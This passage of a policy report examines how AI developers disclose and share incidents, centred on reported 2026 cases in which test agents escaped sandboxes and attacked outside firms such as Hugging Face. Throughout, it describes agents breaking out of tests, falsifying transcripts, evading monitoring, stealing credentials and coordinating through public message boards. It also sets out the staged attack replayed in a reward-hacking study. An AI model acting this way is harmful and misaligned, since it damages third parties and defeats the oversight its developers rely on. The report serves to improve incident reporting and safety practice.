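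The review was most valuable for prompting Anthropic to recheck its own work, which had little to do with redaction. METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not pushed the model to change its chain of thought. Anthropic replied that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Preparing material for METR also led Anthropic to its overlooked test runs in August 2026.

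Anthropic could also review METR's text before publication, but made no changes. METR understood that the review was meant to prevent leaks of confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the list. It had hoped to check them by interviewing staff, but had completed only one interview by the time it published.

This review took about ten weeks, compared with four for the investigation at OpenAI. It also covered whether the report left out anything important, which METR could not judge for OpenAI's technical report because it had not seen that report in advance.

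### A procedure for redacting

1. Write the full report first and keep an unaltered copy. Investigators can then compare it with the public version.
2. Mark every removal where it occurs and name the kind of information, such as "number of training tasks removed". Mark omissions that readers would expect to find, such as the prompt, even if they were never in the draft.
3. Give a specific reason. "Intellectual property" is too broad, while "would reveal how much computing power we use for training" lets an outsider judge the claim.
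4. Put a rough figure or a general description in the gap if that would still let another developer act.
5. State the effect of each removal on the conclusions, and separately on a reader's ability to check for the same fault.
6. Name everyone outside the company who has read the full text, say who chose the questions they examined, and list what they did not examine.
7. Let the outside reader write the redaction statement, and agree in advance that the company cannot edit it.

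For the 40 false invoices, the statement might read: "The company removed the number of training tasks with the faulty scoring rule, because that number would reveal the scale of its training. This does not affect the finding about the cause, but readers cannot tell how common the fault was. The company also removed customers' names to protect their privacy, which does not affect the findings. We read the full report and chose our own questions. We did not examine how managers responded to the first complaints."

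## Deciding who receives which version

A detail that is too sensitive for a public report may still be safe to give to a regulator, or to the few companies that could repeat the failure. So the writer must decide who receives each detail as well as which to publish. Part of this choice is set by law, because some reports are compulsory. But the main US laws require almost nothing about causes, and neither they nor the European rules do much to inform other developers.

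### What the law requires a report to say

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the final wording of the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, follows the same pattern. All three require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four events:

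1. Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The laws define such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
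4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies, summarises what signatories must report.

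| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Required causal detail | Confidentiality | What reaches other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | One of the four events | 15 days after discovery | None, only "a short and plain statement" of the incident | Exempt from public records requests | An anonymised yearly summary, from January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred | The same | The same | An anonymised yearly summary, from January 2028 |
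| Illinois SB 315 | The same | 72 hours, as in New York | The same | The same | An anonymised yearly summary, from January 2029 |
| EU AI Act and Code | Serious harm to people, rights, property, the environment or critical infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution | The chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Nothing routinely |

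A company could meet the American content rules with the first of the two invoice reports, which gave the date and the number of false invoices but no cause. The company may file an amended report when it learns more, but none of the three laws requires one.

Who receives the reports helps explain why the states ask for so little. Wei and Heim treat the choice of recipient as a separate design decision. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, and Illinois's go to its emergency management agency and attorney general. An emergency office mainly needs to know whether people are in danger, and all three laws require a warning within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Details about a flawed scoring rule are of little use to such an office unless it can pass them on.

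The yearly summaries are a slow way to do that. If a developer reported an incident in mid-January 2027, California and New York would not have to mention it until January 2028, and Illinois not until January 2029. The summaries must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets. If there are only one or two incidents in a year, an agency may be unable to explain what happened without identifying the company.

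New York has the best chance of improving on this through regulation. Its new office may set further reporting or publication requirements, including requirements for information after an incident and plans to share it. It could require the company to explain the cause some weeks after the first report, once the company has had time to test its explanation.

The European rules already have companies report in stages, which suits causes that take weeks to confirm. But the Code does not say how far back a root cause analysis must go, so a company might stop at the software flaw. The deadline for the final report also depends on when the incident is resolved. A behaviour that a model learned in training may never be fully resolved, so the company could keep sending updates without ever filing a final report.

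Companies may also fear that a candid account will be used against them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission also wants companies to track relevant information before an incident occurs, because evidence is easily lost or overwritten.

### Whether the laws covered the Hugging Face break-in

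California's law did not require OpenAI to report the July 2026 break-in, according to *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* by KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. KQED explains that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The first reason rules out three of the four triggers, since nobody was hurt and there is no public evidence of damage close to $1 billion. But KQED's account omits the fourth trigger, deception of the developer, which requires no injury. The exclusion is also narrower than KQED suggests, because it applies to evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking.

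A regulator could therefore argue that the fourth trigger applied. METR found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. The Next Web reports that agents evaded automated security checks at both companies. The agents also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm in June. OpenAI could reply that the false entries METR found were obvious tests, and that none of this showed a materially greater risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Much of the evidence emerged weeks later, so a company could honestly have concluded in July that it had nothing to report.

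New York and Illinois use the same four triggers, so their laws would leave the same doubt. A 72-hour deadline doesn't apply to an incident the law doesn't cover. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but that the work isn't finished.

There are two arguments that European law did not apply either. One is that the reporting duty covers only models on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the work. The other, which Küsters makes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, is that Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market.

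Both arguments have weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, was already on the market, although the copies involved were running in an internal test. The research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. The effect on Hugging Face was the same whether or not the company meant to test its model there.

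OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but that does not settle whether the law required it to. OpenAI also reported a separate incident involving a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has said which obligation applied. Nothing was stolen in that case and nobody has shown measurable harm, so it is hard to say which of the Code's deadlines would have started.

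### What the European Commission has done since

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was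 whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

The Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption.

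The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. A company with sales of $500 million, about the smallest that California counts as a large frontier developer, could be fined at most $15 million. California can impose at most $1 million per violation. American authorities are investigating OpenAI as well. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and that 15 states had earlier told the company to preserve its documents.

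These inquiries may uncover causes that the public reports left out, but neither the Commission nor the states have to turn what they learn into advice for other developers. A company facing a large fine also has a strong incentive to answer narrowly.

### What developers share privately

The main private channel belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its member firms, which now include Meta, have signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, according to the Future of Life Institute:

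- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws that could compromise AI safety or security
- threats involving unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society

The agreement is narrow and focuses on national security and public safety. The flaws in OpenAI's package service clearly belong to the first category. A model's habit of probing its sandbox might fit the first or the third. It is less clear that either category would cover the training tasks that rewarded the habit, which other developers would find hardest to discover on their own.

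In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute could not determine how the members had implemented the agreement or how much they used it. It also found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and no public evidence that xAI systematically shared such information with other companies.

In late May 2026, an OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet, but Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI's public notice on 21 July. Neither company has mentioned an earlier private warning. Members may well have exchanged other warnings that remain secret, so this one case cannot show that the channel is useless.

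### Marking who may see a document

Security teams mark sensitive documents with the Traffic Light Protocol, or TLP, which an international association of incident response teams called FIRST maintains. It has five labels:

- **TLP:RED:** only the individuals who receive the information directly, for example in a meeting.
- **TLP:AMBER+STRICT:** people in the recipient's organisation who need to know.
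- **TLP:AMBER:** the same people, and clients of the organisation who need the information to protect themselves.
- **TLP:GREEN:** the recipient's wider community, but not through public channels.
- **TLP:CLEAR:** anyone.

A recipient who wants to share a document more widely has to ask the sender. The labels rely on trust and have no legal force of their own, so a company that includes trade secrets will also want a confidentiality agreement.

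When a company labels an AI incident report with TLP, it should explicitly permit recipients to share the report with contractors who need to fix the problem. An outside firm built the misconfigured test environment behind Anthropic's July incidents, and neither AMBER label would clearly let a developer show the report to such a firm, because it is a supplier rather than part of the developer or one of its clients. GREEN means the cybersecurity community unless the sender names another, so a warning about training tasks should name the people who train and test models. Otherwise it may circulate widely without reaching them.

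Sharing between rivals also raises a competition law question, because companies that exchange prices, costs or plans may be coordinating instead of competing. In 2014, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause problems. A description of a faulty training task is fairly similar to cyber threat information, but release dates and agreements to delay a product are not, so a lawyer should check that the document contains neither.

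### One incident in three versions

The 40 false invoices show how the versions might differ. This example adds two invented details: the company bought the mail task from a supplier, and its staff ignored an early alert.

| Level of cause | Public version | Added for other developers | Added for the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical fault | The practice mail server crashed during the test | The server software and version, and the error that appears before a crash | Complete logs |
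| Test design | The sandbox still allowed connections to the live server | The exact network rule that allowed them, and how to search for similar rules | A list of every other test that used the same rule |
| Training | The scoring counted every delivered message, whichever server carried it, and the model switched servers in 2% of training attempts at mail tasks | The supplier's name, the task's identifier, and excerpts of the model's reasoning when it switched servers | The number of affected tasks, their share of all training, and the scoring program |
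| Organisation | Nobody had the job of checking what the sandbox could reach, and an alert went unanswered for two days | Nothing further | Who saw the alert, what they knew, and why they let the test continue |

The public version alone passes all three tests of transfer. The version for other developers lets them do the same checks faster. An engineer who has bought the same task can find it by its identifier, and can use the reasoning excerpts to test whether a monitor recognises similar reasoning. The raw reasoning that OpenAI kept out of METR's public report could have been used to test monitors in the same way.

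The regulator needs to judge the company's conduct, so it receives the names and the decisions. It would also receive the customers' names and losses, which do not help explain the cause.

Who should receive a detail depends on who could misuse it. The network rule might help an attacker, but other developers could use it safely, so it belongs in their version. The share of training devoted to mail tasks should stay out of that version, even if it is sent privately, because those developers are the most likely to exploit it. A regulator or an independent investigator can hold that detail instead and publish a conclusion such as "the faulty tasks were too common to dismiss as a rare accident".

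OpenAI kept reasoning budgets out of METR's report. A private version for other developers that included these figures would have given them to OpenAI's rivals.

All three versions should list the same causes, and each cause should have the same label (established, supported or conjectured) in every version. If the public version listed the mail server as the cause while the regulator's listed the scoring rule, most readers would fix the wrong thing. Each version should also state that the others exist and what kind of detail they add, as a redaction statement does.

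### Readers who are left out

The main objection to private versions is that they exclude small developers, academics and foreign laboratories. The largest firms would get earlier warnings and have fewer failures, and could then use their better safety record to win customers. If they also decided who receives the private versions, they could keep that advantage.

The excluded readers may need the information just as much. Small companies also run agents in sandboxes with shared package services. Chinese developers are only months behind the leading American companies and may soon meet the same failures. Outsiders can also be the first to notice a problem. A channel open only to frontier developers would have excluded Hugging Face, for example. The company detected the agents' July intrusion, shut it down without help and disclosed it on 16 July, KQED reports. OpenAI connected the attack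 to its own tests days later.

Some details would reach no one if they couldn't be shared with a limited group. A company that must either publish a detail or withhold it will often withhold it, especially if it involves raw reasoning or an unpatched network rule. A warning that reaches only five large developers can still prevent an incident that would have harmed many people, including customers of small companies.

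According to The Next Web, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish agents' traces, showing what engineers asked for and what the agents did. This would give every reader the same version and make it much harder for companies to write selective accounts. But companies would still have to remove any exploit code from the traces or delay its release.

The reply is convincing only if the private version adds to the public one. A company could put the training cause in the version for developers, publish only the sandbox fault, and claim to have told everyone who needed to know. The company should therefore write the public version first and make it complete enough to pass the three tests before writing any other.

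Membership could depend on what an organisation does rather than its size. Any group that trains models by RL or tests agents in sandboxes, including university laboratories and government testers such as AISI, might join if it can keep the material secure. Foreign laboratories are harder to include, because a company may not trust them with exploit details and its government may forbid the exchange. Governments could at least pass them a less detailed warning, through an arrangement like the international pilot Singapore has proposed.

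The restriction on who can read the developers' version should also expire, perhaps six months after the incident. The company would then publish that version, leaving out only details for which it can name a remaining danger.

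## Judging a report by what other developers did with it

A report that passes the tests of transfer could help another developer, but it may not have done so. In the summer of 2026, several organisations searched their own records in the weeks after OpenAI's first notice about the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic later rebuilt the attack as a simulation. These cases are few, but they suggest how much detail each kind of action needed.

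### The searches after 21 July

OpenAI gave only an outline of the attack in its first notice, on 21 July, but the notice prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review two days later and found worrying transcripts the same day. It stopped all its hacking tests and had identified three incidents by the next day. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed the attacks.

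Other organisations followed, though not always for the same reason.

| Organisation | Date | What prompted the search | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Began 23 July | OpenAI's notice | Three incidents, and a fourth in August |
| AISI | Began 28 July | Its own security alert | 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs |
| OpenAI (tests by an outside firm) | Published 5 August | Unclear | A model attacked a real website that shared its fictional target's name |
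| Meta | Confirmed 5 August | Unclear | A model exploited a flaw in another company's systems |
| Google | Learned at the end of July | Somebody told the company | Gemini had broken into three companies in May |
| METR | Published 31 August | Unclear | No evidence so far of agents hacking outsiders |

AISI discovered its incident when its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It then started auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. The case therefore doesn't seem to be a response to OpenAI's notice, although it came a week later.

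Meta's incident became public through a report in The Information, which Meta then confirmed, according to Fortune (2026). Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traces the incident to a configuration error that gave the model internet access. Rigsby's *Meta AI Model Hacks External System During Security Test* reports that Meta planned to publish a full retrospective. METR (2026) described its own result as an initial scan and promised a more detailed update.

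Four of the companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, had incidents in tests run by Irregular, a security firm that tests models for AI developers. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Google learned of its own incidents within days. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a review in which the firm found that some of its environments had unintentionally allowed internet access.

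Most likely, Anthropic's search exposed the problem and Irregular then checked its work for other clients. If so, OpenAI's notice directly prompted only one known search, and a private message to a shared supplier led to several of the later discoveries. The supplier's name would then be one of the most useful details anyone shared that summer.

### How much credit the notice deserves

Anthropic was already worried about security before 21 July, so it might have found its incidents anyway. In early April it had begun a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, and it moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

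But Anthropic acknowledges that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found it only after reading OpenAI's notice. This is good evidence that the notice caused Anthropic's search, but much weaker evidence that a similar notice would have the same effect on a company with fewer staff or less interest in the problem.

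Counting public disclosures would be a poor way to measure learning. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of its incidents in July and judged that they did not require disclosure. Willison notes that Google confirmed them on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal contacted it. Google reasoned that Gemini had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes Google as one of the only AI labs that had not yet disclosed a security lapse. Google could have corrected its tests in August without outsiders knowing, and another company could have searched its records, found nothing and said nothing.

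Developers could make learning easier to measure by publishing a few sentences each time an incident report prompts them to search their records. They would name the report, the detail they used and the records they searched, and say what they found. Searches that found nothing are worth publishing too, because they help other developers estimate how common the problem is.

### What the short notice left out

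To start looking, Anthropic only needed to know that a model in a supposedly sealed test might reach the internet and attack a real company. It got the rest of the information from its own transcripts. Knowing the exact flaw in OpenAI's package service would not have helped, because Anthropic's models had used a connection that somebody left open by mistake.

Leaving out the agents' message board may have mattered more. OpenAI's responders knew about the board by 27 June, but the company first described it publicly on 5 August, at Black Hat, as Fortune reports. Meanwhile, AISI's agents were doing something similar. Between 25 and 28 July, one of them left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It included instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

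If OpenAI had mentioned the message board on 21 July, AISI would have had four days to start looking for messages between runs. It might not have managed this in time, since it had no monitor built to watch the test. But the warning would have been relevant, and OpenAI could have given it without explaining how to exploit the package service.

OpenAI also did not advise other developers to check their own tests. It encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models instead. Nine days later, Anthropic explicitly encouraged other labs to carry out reviews like its own, a request that takes one sentence and reveals no secrets.

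### Anthropic's reward-hacking study

Anthropic suspected that flawed training environments had partly caused its own incidents, and it had been trying to remove them for months. For its August study, it trained a model from its large Opus class on 80 of these environments to find out what happens if they aren't removed. Each one had either produced reward hacking in an earlier training run or been found vulnerable to it in Anthropic's quality review.

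Anthropic then tested the model in simulations where another language model supplied the responses from every tool and website. The model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. It also gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task. In the hacking simulations, several released models and the version of the model from before this training all misbehaved less.

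The comparison with the earlier version is the study's best evidence, because the extra training is the most obvious difference between the two. The study is less informative about ordinary training, because all 80 of its environments were open to reward hacking. Anthropic's spring review flagged over 10% of its production environments, and some of those had other problems. A model that meets a few flawed tasks among many sound ones may learn much less from the flawed ones. Anthropic also found that training in respecting limits can substantially reduce reward hacking, and it does not think cheating in training was the only cause of the summer's incidents.

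### Replaying the attack on Hugging Face

One of the simulations was a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, which Anthropic described more fully in September. To get the answer, the model had to go through these stages:

1. It receives a hacking task that it cannot complete honestly, and learns that exploiting an unrelated flaw will not count.
2. It exploits a simulated package manager to get administrator credentials and control of a machine with internet access. It may also find a message board there, with notes from other agents about attacking Hugging Face.
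3. It uploads a malicious dataset to a simulated Hugging Face, which leaks a service token, a credential that one program uses to identify itself to another.
4. It uses the token to read a private dataset.

Anthropic made each exploit easy so that the test would measure a model's willingness to attack rather than its skill. None of the eight production models attacked. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to reward hack attacked 38% of the time, with a margin of error from about 26% to 52%.

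Those figures fit 19 attacks in 50 runs. If Anthropic also ran each production model 50 times, a model with no attacks could still have a true attack rate of up to about 6% (1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058, at 95% confidence). Even much lower rates would matter, because OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents. At one attack per thousand runs, 10,000 agents would produce about ten attacks.

The results for Claude Mythos 5 are a good reason not to rely on a single replay. It never attacked in the Hugging Face simulation, which replayed OpenAI's incident. But in another simulation, which recreated Anthropic's and AISI's incidents, it took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

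The replay also differs from the real attack in ways that could change the result. The notes on the message board were already there when the model started, whereas OpenAI's agents could answer and pressure one another for days. Models may also realise they are in a simulation. Anthropic thinks this tends to make harmful actions more likely, but a model that suspects it is in a safety test might behave unusually well.

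Even so, the replay supports the conclusion that training on tasks that reward cheating can make a model willing to carry out a long attack that the production models in the same test did not attempt. It does not prove that this kind of training caused OpenAI's incident, because Anthropic used its own model and environments.

### Which published details the replay needed

Anthropic thanked OpenAI for sharing details publicly but did not list the ones it used. Comparing the simulation with the public accounts gives a rough idea of which details those were.

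| Part of the replay | Where the detail was public |
|---|---|
| A package service that leads to the internet | OpenAI's notice, 21 July |
| A service token stolen from Hugging Face | Hugging Face's technical timeline, 28 July |
| Notes from other agents on the package service | OpenAI's Black Hat talk, 5 August |
| A rule that unrelated flaws do not count | METR's report, 26 August, and possibly ExploitGym's public prompts before that |

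A developer working from the 21 July notice alone could have built only part of this simulation. The fuller accounts added the message board and the steps inside Hugging Face. The table includes no working exploit code and none of OpenAI's training tasks. Anthropic could invent easy exploits because it needed to recreate the choices the agents faced, not the software.

OpenAI's main finding about training probably came too late to inspire Anthropic's reward-hacking study. OpenAI published it on 26 August, and Anthropic published its results five days later, which left very little time to plan the study, train a model and test it. Anthropic had also been monitoring its training for reward hacking since Claude Sonnet 3.7. The two companies seem to have reached similar explanations independently. This makes the explanation more believable, but it isn't an example of one developer learning a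 training cause from another's report.

Anthropic does credit OpenAI with one change to its security. It wrote that OpenAI's disclosure had made clear that Anthropic should strengthen the sandbox itself, and it moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to better-isolated machines. Anthropic also asked outside testers to confirm that every task is solvable and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims that may be false ("You do not have internet access"). AISI had announced checks for solvable tasks on 4 August, but both organisations had seen agents misbehave on faulty tasks, so either could have reached this idea independently.

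A fuller account also helped an organisation that does not develop frontier models. In September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had used public wikis to exchange thousands of messages. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then checked its own sites and found edits by OpenAI's agents, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool and hundreds of thousands of data queries. According to Willison, the agents first edited Wikipedia's practice pages on 12 May, one day after their first test edits on another wiki. The important details for this search were what kind of website the agents had used and how they had used it.

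### Lessons that developers did not take up

Developers did too little in response to some warnings that were public before July. Anthropic had already reported that its Mythos model escaped a sandbox during a safety test and emailed a researcher, as Fortune noted on the day of OpenAI's notice. A reader could have concluded that such tests needed live monitoring. But OpenAI ran ExploitGym without its chain-of-thought monitors, and Anthropic did not apply the lesson to the tests that outside firms ran for it.

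UK AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts when the models it was testing included OpenAI's o1, and published the results to encourage other evaluators to review theirs. The analysis mostly concerned problems with test quality, such as refusals and faulty tools, but regularly reading transcripts would also help to catch agents leaving their task. In July 2026, AISI was still relying on general security monitoring to notice what its agents did on the internet.

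AISI's test also ran with open internet access from 25 July, four days after OpenAI had described what its models did once they got online. AISI says it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. A direct recommendation from OpenAI, such as "pause any hacking test with internet access until someone is watching it live", might have led AISI to revisit it sooner, while more technical detail might not have.

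These cases do not prove that anyone read a warning and dismissed it, because the right people may never have seen it or may have been working on a response when the incident happened. Developers could help settle this by recording which outside reports they reviewed and what they decided to do about each. After an incident, investigators could check whether a relevant warning had reached the team that ran the test.

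### A checklist for scoring a report

These ten questions can help a writer check a draft or a reader judge a published report. Each answer earns 2 points if another developer could act on it, 1 if it is vague or incomplete, and 0 if it is missing.

1. Conditions: which models took part, and what were their task, tools and permissions?
2. Route: what steps led from the task to the harm?
3. Causes: what do investigators know about test design, training and the organisation, beyond the technical fault?
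4. Confidence: how sure are they of each cause, on what evidence, and what else could explain it?
5. Frequency: in how many runs did the behaviour occur, and out of how many?
6. Safeguards: which ones were off, missing or ineffective, and why?
7. Detection: what signal revealed the problem, and how long after it began?
8. Correction: what exactly did the company change?
9. Test of the correction: how does the company know that the change works?
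10. Gaps and updates: what is still unknown or withheld, and when will the next version appear?

OpenAI's notice of 21 July, without its later updates, scores 9 out of 20.

| Line | Score | What OpenAI published | What a low score costs the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 2 | Two models with reduced refusals, a hacking test, and network access only through a package service | Cannot tell which of its own tests are similar |
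| Route | 2 | A flaw in the package service, a machine with internet access, then stolen credentials and more flaws at Hugging Face | Does not know which records to search |
| Causes | 0 | Only that the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution | Repairs the sandbox and keeps the tasks or rewards that encouraged the attack |
| Confidence | 1 | A general statement that the findings were preliminary | May spend weeks fixing something that was only a guess |
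| Frequency | 0 | Nothing | Cannot estimate how many transcripts to read |
| Safeguards | 1 | Filters were off on purpose, with no mention of the missing monitors | May leave the same monitors off |
| Detection | 1 | Both companies' security teams noticed the activity, with no signal or dates | Cannot set up the same alert or compare its own response time |
| Correction | 1 | "Strict controls" on infrastructure, and stronger protections to come | Has to design its own fix |
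| Test of the correction | 0 | Nothing | May copy a fix that does not work |
| Gaps and updates | 1 | A promise to share more, without a date or a list of open questions | May mistake the first account for the full one |

This notice prompted Anthropic's search despite scoring less than half marks. The search depended mainly on the conditions and the route, and the notice scored full marks on both. A single total would not show this, so a scorer should publish the score for each of the ten lines.

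Investigators need time to establish causes, count incidents and test a fix, so a zero on those lines is acceptable in a first notice but a serious failing in a final report. The gaps on safeguards and detection are harder to excuse, since OpenAI could have checked within days which monitors had been running and which alert had led it to the problem. In its updates of 28 and 29 July, OpenAI named Artifactory, disclosed that its models had also used accounts on four other services in the attack, and announced METR's assessment. Those additions improved the description of the attack route and the record of updates, but the three zeros would remain.

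Two engineers who did not write the report should score it separately. If one scores a line as 2 and the other scores it as 0, they can compare what each would do next based on that line, and the writer can add whatever the engineer who gave it 0 was missing.
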